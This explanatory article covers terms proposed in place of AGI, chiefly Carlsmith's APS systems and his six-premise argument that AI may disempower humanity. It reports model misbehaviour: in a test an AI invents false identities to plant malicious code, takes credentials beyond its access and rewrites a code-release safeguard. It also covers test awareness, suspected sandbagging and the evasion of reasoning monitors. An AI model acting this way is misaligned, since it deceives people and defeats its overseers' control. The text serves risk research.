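# Concepts of dangerous AI proposed in place of AGI: APS systems, PASTA, the drop-in remote worker and the "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

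## Why writers on AI risk looked for terms other than AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. AI companies have made it their goal, forecasters argue about when it will arrive, and people who worry about AI often speak as if the danger begins then. Several writers on AI risk think the term is a poor guide to danger, because it compares a machine with a human, and a machine that fails the comparison might do far more harm than one that passes it. Between 2021 and 2024, Joseph Carlsmith, Holden Karnofsky, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei each described a more specific kind of AI, focusing on what it could do to the world.

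### What AGI has meant

Even the most familiar idea of AGI, a single machine as intelligent as a person, is ambiguous. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) distinguishes three meanings of the related term "human-level AI". It could mean a single system that is as intelligent as a human in some generic sense, or one that can do anything a given human can do, whether that human is an average one, the best one or any one at all. It could also mean that machines collectively can do roughly every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers this third meaning, which a society could satisfy with thousands of specialized machines, none of which has to match a human by itself.

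Writers sometimes use AGI to mean one of these. At other times they mean a system that can learn new tasks as people do, whatever it can do today. For example, a bright school-leaver can learn accountancy but can't do it yet, while tax software does part of it well without being able to learn. Carlsmith complains that the standard contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" blurs the difference between learning a task and performing it. He adds that some people mean little more by AGI than "the big AI thing".

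Other definitions are based on the labor market. OpenAI's founding charter defines AGI in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. One could measure that in principle, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the wording doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means.

Superintelligence is a stronger term than AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for an intellect that greatly outdoes humans in virtually every domain of interest. According to Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, the two terms have begun to merge in casual use, although generality and intelligence are different things. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks that the first large language models were general but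 barely articulate, and that AGI therefore arrived with them.

Attempts to define AGI precisely have given the term more meanings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. Drawing on a theory of human intelligence from psychometrics, it divides cognition into ten abilities worth ten points each and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues state that the score concerns human-level AI and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

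In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined how much the verdict on whether a system is AGI depends on the definition. The test case was the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, definitions based on task performance supported the claim, while those based on psychometric profile, efficiency in learning new skills, or a ladder of capability levels did not. Economic definitions gave no answer because evidence that AI was replacing labor was lacking. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the tally is more an illustration than a measurement. Even so, better evidence about a system will not bring people to agree on whether it is AGI if they define the term differently.

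### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model built to operate a computer much as a person would. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. He told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had originally predicted (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced without qualification that AGI had arrived. A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man had named a definition or a test.

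ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its test ARC-AGI-3 puts the player into small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives Astra a score of 99.9% when it ran with OpenAI's own software for carrying its reasoning from one move to the next. At its maximum effort setting, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, the best score was 62.7%, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too. It concluded, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and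 closed goals, unlike the real world.

The same model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation, according to an OpenAI figure that AGI Society set beside the ARC result. People could reasonably disagree about whether these results make Astra AGI, depending on how they define the term. The ARC result could count strongly in its favor if AGI means learning new things as efficiently as people do, but the AutomationBench score could count against it if AGI means doing most paid work.

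Despite higher benchmark scores, informed people still disagree about when AGI arrives, with dates ranging from 2023 to 2029. OpenAI's best model scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, and by mid-November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all passed 97%, according to ARC Prize. Yet in October Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, still expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which listed continual learning and memory among the abilities he had earlier found missing. In February, before any of these scores, Chen, Belkin and colleagues had answered yes to the question in their title, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived.

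Meanwhile, OpenAI had slowed Astra's release because it decided the model needed more safety testing, a decision that didn't depend on whether Astra was AGI. It judged that Astra could reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety policy, meaning that the model could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Axios reported the delay in the same article as Brockman's remark.

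### Two complaints about human-likeness

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or the breakdown of the social and political order. An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, a definition Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord. Extinction would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control over what happens to them. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, provided the survivors could rebuild.

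AI does not seem to need to resemble a human to cause a disaster. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, said he chose a new term partly to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over AGI. He thought that AI could make this the most important century in history without being general, and that something narrower "would be plenty". Carlsmith took a similar view of risk, which he thought depended on whether AI systems were capable enough for any attempt of theirs to gain power to be worth taking seriously. He argued that they could be that capable without amounting to human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence.

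A virus is a crude but useful example. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a virus can destroy a large animal as a side effect of copying itself, though it is not more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. It only has to solve one specific problem, getting past the immune system. An AI technology that copied itself and used up resources faster than people could respond might do the same to a civilization, even if it did badly on most of an intelligence test.

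These writers reject the idea that AI becomes dangerous only when it reaches AGI, though none of them denies that AGI would be dangerous. Critch and Krueger, for example, grant that superintelligence is plausibly sufficient to threaten human survival. A government that watches for AGI may not notice a narrower system that can already do the damage. Carlsmith admits, however, that a lower threshold also includes systems that might not be very threatening, alone or even together. Carlsmith had yet to hear of a capability threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubted that one exists.

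The other complaint is that comparing AI with humans raises questions that have no bearing on risk. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) set aside the debate over whether AI might have human-like consciousness and emotions, because it did not bear on AI's potential impact on the world. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people now use the term AGI to ask whether a machine has a soul or is conscious. Joscha Bach, another researcher in Musser's article, withholds the label because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire Internet. He may well be right about intelligence, but needing that much data does not make a system that can design a pathogen any safer.

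This complaint goes too far if it treats human-likeness as irrelevant to risk. The ability to learn on the job and retain that knowledge makes a system more like a human, and it also affects whether the system could carry out a plan that takes months. Some comparison with people is also necessary, since people would have to stop a dangerous system. Carlsmith's own definition requires AI to outperform the best humans, but only at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion, engineering and military strategy.

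### Defining AI by its effect

The first well-developed alternative defined AI by its effects rather than by comparison with humans. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was planning to make the risks of advanced AI one of its main priorities, and Karnofsky wanted a term for AI with the largest possible effects. Karnofsky's essay gave a short definition of transformative AI as AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, later published *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* to distinguish this meaning from the milder one in ordinary talk of "transformative technologies" and a "4th industrial revolution".

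Since the short definition leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a longer one. AI counts as transformative if it meets any of these descriptions:

- It can do everything that human scientists would need to do, unaided, to develop a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of employing people.
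- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could satisfy the first or the third description and still lack most human abilities. Karnofsky wanted to include such systems because they might bring different risks and benefits from a superintelligence, and because including them allows for many possible routes to transformative AI, some of which do not require copying most of what a brain does. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) gives much the same reason for the term's appeal, saying that the older labels all imply that human-like or very general systems are the main concern.

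Critch and Krueger use the term "prepotent AI" for a narrower category than transformative AI, some of which people could halt or undo. An AI system or technology is prepotent if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of humans then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed that they should. Redirecting the change does not count as stopping it. The system does not have to be a single agent, or an agent at all; any collection of automated decision-making units can qualify. Prepotent AI does not by definition cause extinction. Critch and Krueger use "misaligned prepotent AI" for technology whose deployment would leave the human species unable to survive.

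In a footnote, Carlsmith objects to defining AI by the transformation it causes. The disempowerment of humanity by AI would certainly be a transformation on Karnofsky's scale, but that transformation is what the forecaster is trying to predict, so "it's the result, not the cause". Similarly, defining a town-flooding storm as a storm that floods the town is clear, but it doesn't help anyone spot one on the radar. Prepotence has the same problem in a worse form, because the surest proof that humanity cannot stop a technology is that humanity has tried and failed.

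The objection is right about forecasting, but the effect-based terms are still useful. They help a funder who wants to know which problems could be enormous, because they cover every route to an enormous outcome, including routes nobody has thought of. Carlsmith concedes that one could simply talk about AI systems that cause existential catastrophes and leave out agency and objectives. But explaining why anyone should expect such systems would then require describing a mechanism. The older terms already do this in part. The first two items on Karnofsky's list are abilities that one could look for before any revolution takes place. Critch and Krueger also name abilities that might make AI prepotent: research that outdoes the world's best scientists and engineers combined, very fast self-replication, and skill at manipulating whole nations.

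Defining dangerous AI by the properties that cause harm has its own risk, because whoever writes the definition has to guess which properties those are. If the guess is wrong, the definition may leave out the dangerous system. Carlsmith acknowledged this, and named confusion over ideas such as planning and agency as one of the most likely ways for his argument to be misleading.

Each of the four concepts is such a guess. Carlsmith's APS systems (2021) outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Karnofsky's PASTA (2021), short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", is one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. In 2024 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described the drop-in remote worker,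 an AI agent that a company could take on like a new employee and give any job that a person can do remotely. The same year Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, imagined AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2026 he asked what dangers such a country would pose.

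## APS systems: the three conditions and what meets them

Carlsmith spells out his guess in more detail than the others do. An APS system has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Carlsmith uses the term in the first premise of a six-premise argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. The argument concerns one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems pursue objectives their designers did not intend and gain power over people because power helps with almost any objective. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean things like money and computing power, which are useful to many agents with different aims. He wrote the three conditions to pick out the systems for which this scenario makes sense.

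### What each condition is for

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. These tasks include scientific research, business and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion. The system must come close to automating the tasks completely, so software that merely helps a human hacker work faster doesn't qualify. The condition excludes badly motivated systems that can do nothing important, because they pose little threat.

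Carlsmith does not say how many of these tasks a system must master, and what counts as a powerful skill changes with technology. For example, skill at finding software flaws brings less power once every defender has a machine that finds and fixes them first. He accepts this imprecision because he thinks little in his argument depends on the details. He also considers the threat from all such systems together, so none has to rival humanity on its own.

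Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans to pursue objectives, using a model of the world. The model links actions to their outcomes, and the system uses it to choose actions whose outcomes score well by its own criteria. One of Carlsmith's examples is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. Pulling a hand away from a hot stove isn't planning, because the nervous system simply reacts. He uses the term "planning" rather than just "agency" because people readily say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but few would say that it is planning to.

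A planner has strategic awareness if the world model it uses to make plans represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and the environment. As a rough test, the system should be able to work out, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A system that could write a good essay on power but never used that knowledge to choose what to do would not meet this condition.

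Carlsmith needs planning and strategic awareness because his case for expecting AI to seek power rests on power being useful. More money, more computing power and a longer life would help a system achieve most objectives, but a system has that reason to seek them only if it chooses actions for their consequences and can see what the consequences of having power would be. A Go program chooses its moves very well, but its model of the board doesn't include the electricity supply or the person who might cut it off. Carlsmith doesn't deny that a system without these properties could do a lot of harm, but he thinks people could notice and contain it more easily because it would not be trying to stop them.

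### Planning that is close enough to predict by

People disagree about whether humans really consult a model of the world and pick the action with the best outcome. Carlsmith's argument requires only that humans do something similar enough that others can, at least sometimes, predict their behavior by assuming they plan this way. If a colleague wants to be in San Francisco by tomorrow morning and knows that the train takes days, one can expect the colleague to buy a plane ticket, however the brain produces that decision. Carlsmith applies the same standard to AI systems, both for planning and for strategic awareness.

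This makes the definition much more inclusive than the picture of AI as a machine that relentlessly maximizes a single quantity. Carlsmith doesn't require any of the following:

- **A utility function.** The system need not contain an explicit formula for what it wants, and it need not help anyone to think of it as maximizing expected utility.
- **Simple, long-term or constant goals.** A system can count if it plans only once someone gives it a task and has no objective left when the task is over.
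- **Planning all the time.** Much human behavior is habit or reflex too.
- **Self-modification.** The system need not be able to rewrite itself, or even to learn after its developers have finished training it.
- **A single unified system.** Several systems that don't plan agentically can make up one that does.
- **Any particular way of acting on the world.** Even a system that can only answer questions might qualify.

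Carlsmith illustrates the point about unity with a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, another predicts how each would affect earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find it legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks for other systems. None of the four is designed to raise the company's earnings on its own, but the combination is.

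### Carlsmith's test cases

A thermostat fails the planning condition because it responds to the temperature without using a model of the world to predict the effects of its response. Forest fires and balls rolling down hills fail for the same reason, although a fire reliably produces a certain kind of result.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an agentic planner, but it isn't strategically aware, because its model covers only the Go board. Its successor MuZero, which learns a model of a game such as chess and uses it to plan moves, is also an agentic planner. Carlsmith thought various self-driving cars of 2021 planned too, by combining a route on a map with short-term predictions of what others on the road would do. Neither the route nor the predictions seemed to him broad enough to represent what a car could gain from power over people, though he hadn't looked into this closely.

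AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the strategy game StarCraft, is harder to classify. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over a long game. A human who played that way would certainly be planning, but AlphaStar might have learned a huge stock of good responses without representing their consequences. Carlsmith left the question open. He was equally unsure whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, did something like planning as it produced text, and the text itself did not settle the question. Even if GPT-3 had a sophisticated model of the world, it would have counted as strategically aware only if it used that model to make plans.

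If such a model writes an excellent business plan on request, Carlsmith says this is not agentic planning, because the model doesn't produce the plan in order to choose its own actions. A novelist can likewise plot a perfect bank robbery without intending to commit it. The model's planning might count as agentic if someone connected it to a company's bank account and email and told it to carry out the plan, since the plan would then guide what the system did.

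These verdicts make the planning condition fairly easy to meet. A program that plays board games meets it, so the other two conditions have to exclude most of the harmless systems. AlphaStar and GPT-3 also show that impressive performance is weak evidence of planning. Carlsmith thought that people had often been wrong when they argued that AI would need an ability because humans use it for the same task. He noted that one might have expected writing complex code to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether models like GPT-3 did any.

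### Necessary for danger, but not sufficient

Carlsmith doubted that any capability threshold could be both necessary and sufficient for danger, so he aimed for a necessary one. A threshold of AI that does roughly every job better and more cheaply than people may miss a system that is superb at hacking and persuasion but bad at everything else. Changing the threshold so that superb hacking is enough would include programs that would never threaten anyone.

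The three conditions are necessary only for the kind of catastrophe Carlsmith was studying. A model that helped a terrorist design a pathogen could contribute to millions of deaths without planning anything or understanding power. Carlsmith says there are other reasons to worry about AI.

The conditions also don't cover a system's motives. In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith sorts the prerequisites for a rational attempt at takeover into three groups: the ability to plan in pursuit of goals, the right sort of motives, and incentives that favor the attempt, which include a realistic chance of success. Planning and strategic awareness belong in the first group, and advanced capability affects the chance of success. The APS definition includes nothing from the second group, so a system could meet all three of its conditions and still be content to do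 what people ask.

### Advanced capability in late 2026

Hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks, and it is the one where AI systems have the clearest claim to outperform the best humans. For example, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, in about 60 hours and for roughly $100,000. Browsers use digital signatures to check that a website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

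HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible if someone could find it efficiently, and Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected computation needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would have removed much of its appeal. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew it from consideration.

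Mythos also improved on the best attacks of their type against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. The weakened version scrambles its input seven times instead of ten. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessors but still useless in practice, because the attacker would have to choose about 2¹⁰⁵ messages and get the defender to encrypt them.

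Neither result gave anyone any power, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES is intact. The findings that OpenAI and Anthropic announced on December 5, 2026 are more serious in this respect. In a joint statement, the companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public and kept their methods secret, but they moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. Earlier that week, the US National Security Agency had called recent discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Someone who can break cryptography in everyday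 use may be able to read or alter other people's messages, which is a form of power by almost any definition.

It is not clear that these systems outperform the best humans. Anthropic describes Claude's cryptographic research as on par with that of top experts, which falls slightly short of Carlsmith's condition. It also thinks that many ciphers have had less scrutiny than they deserve, so a model may sometimes find a flaw because few people have looked hard. That explanation is less convincing for AES, which has had more scrutiny than almost any other cipher. The ability is also shared by several models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that on CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks, five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and twelve of the full-strength ones.

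Carlsmith also requires the system to automate the task almost completely, but people helped Mythos. The researcher who worked on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. With AES, Mythos at first kept answering that there was nothing to find. Once it had started on the seven-round version, it needed only three substantive prompts over three days, essentially instructions to aim higher and not to switch to another cipher.

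Checking the AES result took longer than discovering it. Two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. A scientist would count that as a serious gap in automation, but it matters less for hacking, because recovering the key confirms that a runnable attack, like the one on HAWK, works.

The evidence from more ordinary hacking, where OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra at its "critical" level, supports the same conclusion. In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra, running with fewer restrictions than ordinary users get, found two more flaws that were not publicly known and used them in an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals,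 water treatment plants and other infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

The best models of late 2026 therefore meet the capability condition in hacking, or come so close that the difference hardly matters. Carlsmith requires only "some set of tasks", so they do not also have to be the best in the world at military strategy or sales.

### Agents that plan

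AI companies now sell their models largely as agents that finish long assignments. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. The two scores are not fully comparable, because Astra's covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) explains. A high score on long tasks also doesn't prove that the system planned how to complete them, for the same reason that winning at StarCraft doesn't prove planning.

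Anthropic published the reasoning that Mythos wrote out when it found the key idea for the AES attack. Mythos began by reviewing earlier agents' discoveries and the criticisms of their work. It proposed and rejected several mathematical transformations, found one that worked, checked it by proof and by computation, and wrote a report for later agents to build on. On HAWK, one copy of the model dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible while another found a way to exploit it, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The two copies were planning as a group, which Carlsmith's definition allows.

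A test by the UK government's AI Security Institute provides even better evidence. The institute designed it after models had attacked real open-source software projects. GPT-6 Astra was given difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment, where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. According to OpenAI's safety testing report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra targeted software projects that were not part of the challenge in some runs. It invented false identities and made legitimate contributions to a project to win the developers' trust, so that they would later accept malicious code. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

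Honest contributions to somebody else's software help solve a hacking challenge only as a step toward something else. They would have baffled an observer who thought Astra was just producing likely text, but one who assumed it had a goal and a model of how developers behave could have predicted them. Carlsmith's "close enough" standard is meant to capture this kind of behavior.

Carlsmith doesn't require a system's goals to be its own or to last. If MuZero qualifies, so do these agents, even though their goal came from the people who set the challenge and lasted only until the run ended. Mythos even tried to abandon its goal before then, when AES looked too hard.

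### Knowing about power and planning with it

Strategic awareness requires both knowledge and the use of that knowledge in planning. AI systems probably don't lack the knowledge. Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that training AI on huge amounts of internet text seemed a poor way to limit its understanding of its strategic situation, and companies have continued to train AI this way.

Most of the published evidence concerns a narrower ability, which researchers call evaluation awareness: whether a model can tell that it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, told its testers that it suspected a test, or refused to answer, about 13% of the time in one set of evaluations, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* (2025). A year later Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated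 in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, at the same effort setting. Astra's figure rose to 50.6% at its highest setting. Its successor showed still more signs of awareness, according to that model's OpenAI system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The rate depends heavily on how realistic the test is. When OpenAI replayed tens of thousands of its own employees' past coding requests, Astra voiced such suspicions in 9.6% of cases. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which were real work by a mixture of models, so models occasionally mistake real work for a test. The UK institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before doing things they were not supposed to.

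Recognizing a test is only a small part of strategic awareness, because a model that knows it is being tested may still not understand what it could do with power. Test recognition matters here mainly because researchers have tried to separate what a model knows about being tested from how it uses that knowledge.

In the most informative experiment, Anthropic identified patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented ideas such as fake or suspicious content, then suppressed them while the model worked. The model talked much less about being tested and in some cases misbehaved more, so its awareness had been affecting its behavior. Anthropic suspected that recognizing a test simply reminds the model of its ethical principles, and the result doesn't show that the model was planning to fool anyone. Even with its awareness suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

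OpenAI similarly distinguishes between metagaming, in which a model's written reasoning turns to how someone will grade or monitor it, and "oversight gaming", in which the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. To find cases, OpenAI has a second AI model read the reasoning. It concedes that this cannot establish cause and effect, because the second model can only judge whether a thought seems to have led to an action. Anthropic's method of intervening on the model is better for establishing cause and effect.

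Neither method gives direct evidence about power. The most relevant evidence may be the replayed coding requests. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another case, a safeguard blocked the release of unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote it to let the code through. Both times, Astra gained access that nobody had clearly given it, because the access would help with the task. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of 54,218 tasks as serious misbehavior, and none as part of a broader misaligned plan.

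This is strategic awareness on a small scale, and Carlsmith says that the property comes in degrees. Astra showed more of it in the simulated attacks on software projects, where it won people's trust in order to exploit it. But Astra often considered that the projects might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it was sure that nothing was real, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do elsewhere. The models of late 2026 appear to meet the condition to a modest degree, but nobody has shown that they plan with a broad understanding of what they would gain from power over people.

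Strategic awareness remains the hardest of Carlsmith's three conditions to establish. Anyone can check whether a system has broken a cipher, and planning produces a series of steps that make sense only together. But a system's knowledge of power may not be visible until the system acts on it, and a system that understood its position well might see that doing so in front of its testers would be a mistake.

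Reading the model's reasoning helps, but it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about the form of their private reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. On reasoning of moderate length, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra can also do more without writing out its reasoning, and it could underperform on tests when told to without the monitors noticing.

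This could also affect measurements of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra made little or no progress on OpenAI's tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and Mowshowitz suspects that it recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. This is a guess, and the model may not have improved much. Apollo Research saw little misbehavior from GPT-6 Astra, but declined to treat this as substantial evidence either way because the model often recognized the tests and Apollo had little time to run them.

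## From APS systems to human disempowerment: the argument and its critics

Carlsmith defined APS systems in order to ask how likely they are to take power from humanity for good. His argument has six premises, each of which assumes that the ones before it are true. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each of them a probability, looking ahead to 2070:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% |
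| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway. | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways, together causing more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% |
| 5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% |
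| 6. That will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Carlsmith calls a system's behavior misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it comes from a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudges a stock is not misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. Misaligned behavior can be fairly harmless to the wider world. A system that runs an electrical grid might send power only to town A during certain storms, although its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The people of town B may suffer badly, but the system is not seeking power. If it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers who came to disconnect it, it would be seeking power, which is the kind of misalignment that worries Carlsmith.

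Carlsmith assigns a 40% probability to the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform well enough in testing for somebody to want to release them. A system counts as safe here if it never seeks power in unintended ways in any situation it actually encounters.

### Why different goals lead to power

Instrumental convergence is the idea that a few intermediate goals, such as gaining resources and staying in operation, are useful for a very wide range of final goals. For example, an AI agent built to design batteries, one built to sell insurance and one built to win at chess would probably all do better with more computing power, and none could pursue its goal if someone switched it off. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, compares AI systems to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop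 for fuel.

Carlsmith expects that if an APS system sometimes makes plans in pursuit of objectives its designers did not intend, it will by default also seek power they did not intend in some circumstances. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. Training might produce a system that pursues the wrong objective but never considers seizing power as a way to achieve it. But such a system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that is part of its own model of the world, which Carlsmith thinks would be delicate to arrange.

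In a small example from OpenAI, two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both learned to take control of the objects. The hiders even locked away ramps they had no use for, because the seekers could have used the ramps to climb in. Nobody was trying to train the agents out of taking control of objects, so the experiment does not show how hard that would be.

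A common objection is that most people don't seem to want much power, although they plan and understand what power is for. Carlsmith replies that this has a lot to do with the effort and risk of getting it. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. On this view, people seek little power partly because they are about as capable as their neighbors and subject to the same police. He grants that people also care about ethical constraints for their own sake.

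### Multiplying the premises

Each probability assumes that the previous premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%. The best systems of late 2026 come close to meeting the three conditions for APS systems, and companies are eager to build them. If APS systems are certain to become possible, the result rises to 7.9%. If the second premise is also certain, it rises to 9.9%.

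So doubts about whether anyone could or would build APS systems only halved Carlsmith's estimate. Most of his optimism came from the possibility that developers would make the systems safe, or that people would stop the unsafe ones in time.

The later premises behind Carlsmith's 7.9% cover the arrival of APS systems at any time before 2070, so he would have given a somewhat different figure in 2021 if he had known they would arrive within five or six years. An early arrival leaves more years in which something could go wrong and gives researchers less time to learn how to control the systems' objectives. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new numbers for the separate premises. His estimate for a world that already has APS systems must therefore also be above 10%.

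He warned readers not to take any of this arithmetic too seriously. When he put pessimistic and optimistic numbers into the six premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also saw several ways in which multiplying could mislead:

- People find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true. If power-seeking AI had already done $1 trillion of damage, that would be strong evidence that the problem was hard to fix, and someone who forgets this will set the fifth probability too low.
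- People hesitate to call anything 98% likely, so breaking an argument into more steps tends to lower the total.
- The conclusion could be true even if a premise is false. A company might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive.

All three would make the estimate too low. But stating the argument in one step would make it too high, because that hides how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he chose the numbers to be consistent with the longer version.

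### Whether useful AI has to be an agent

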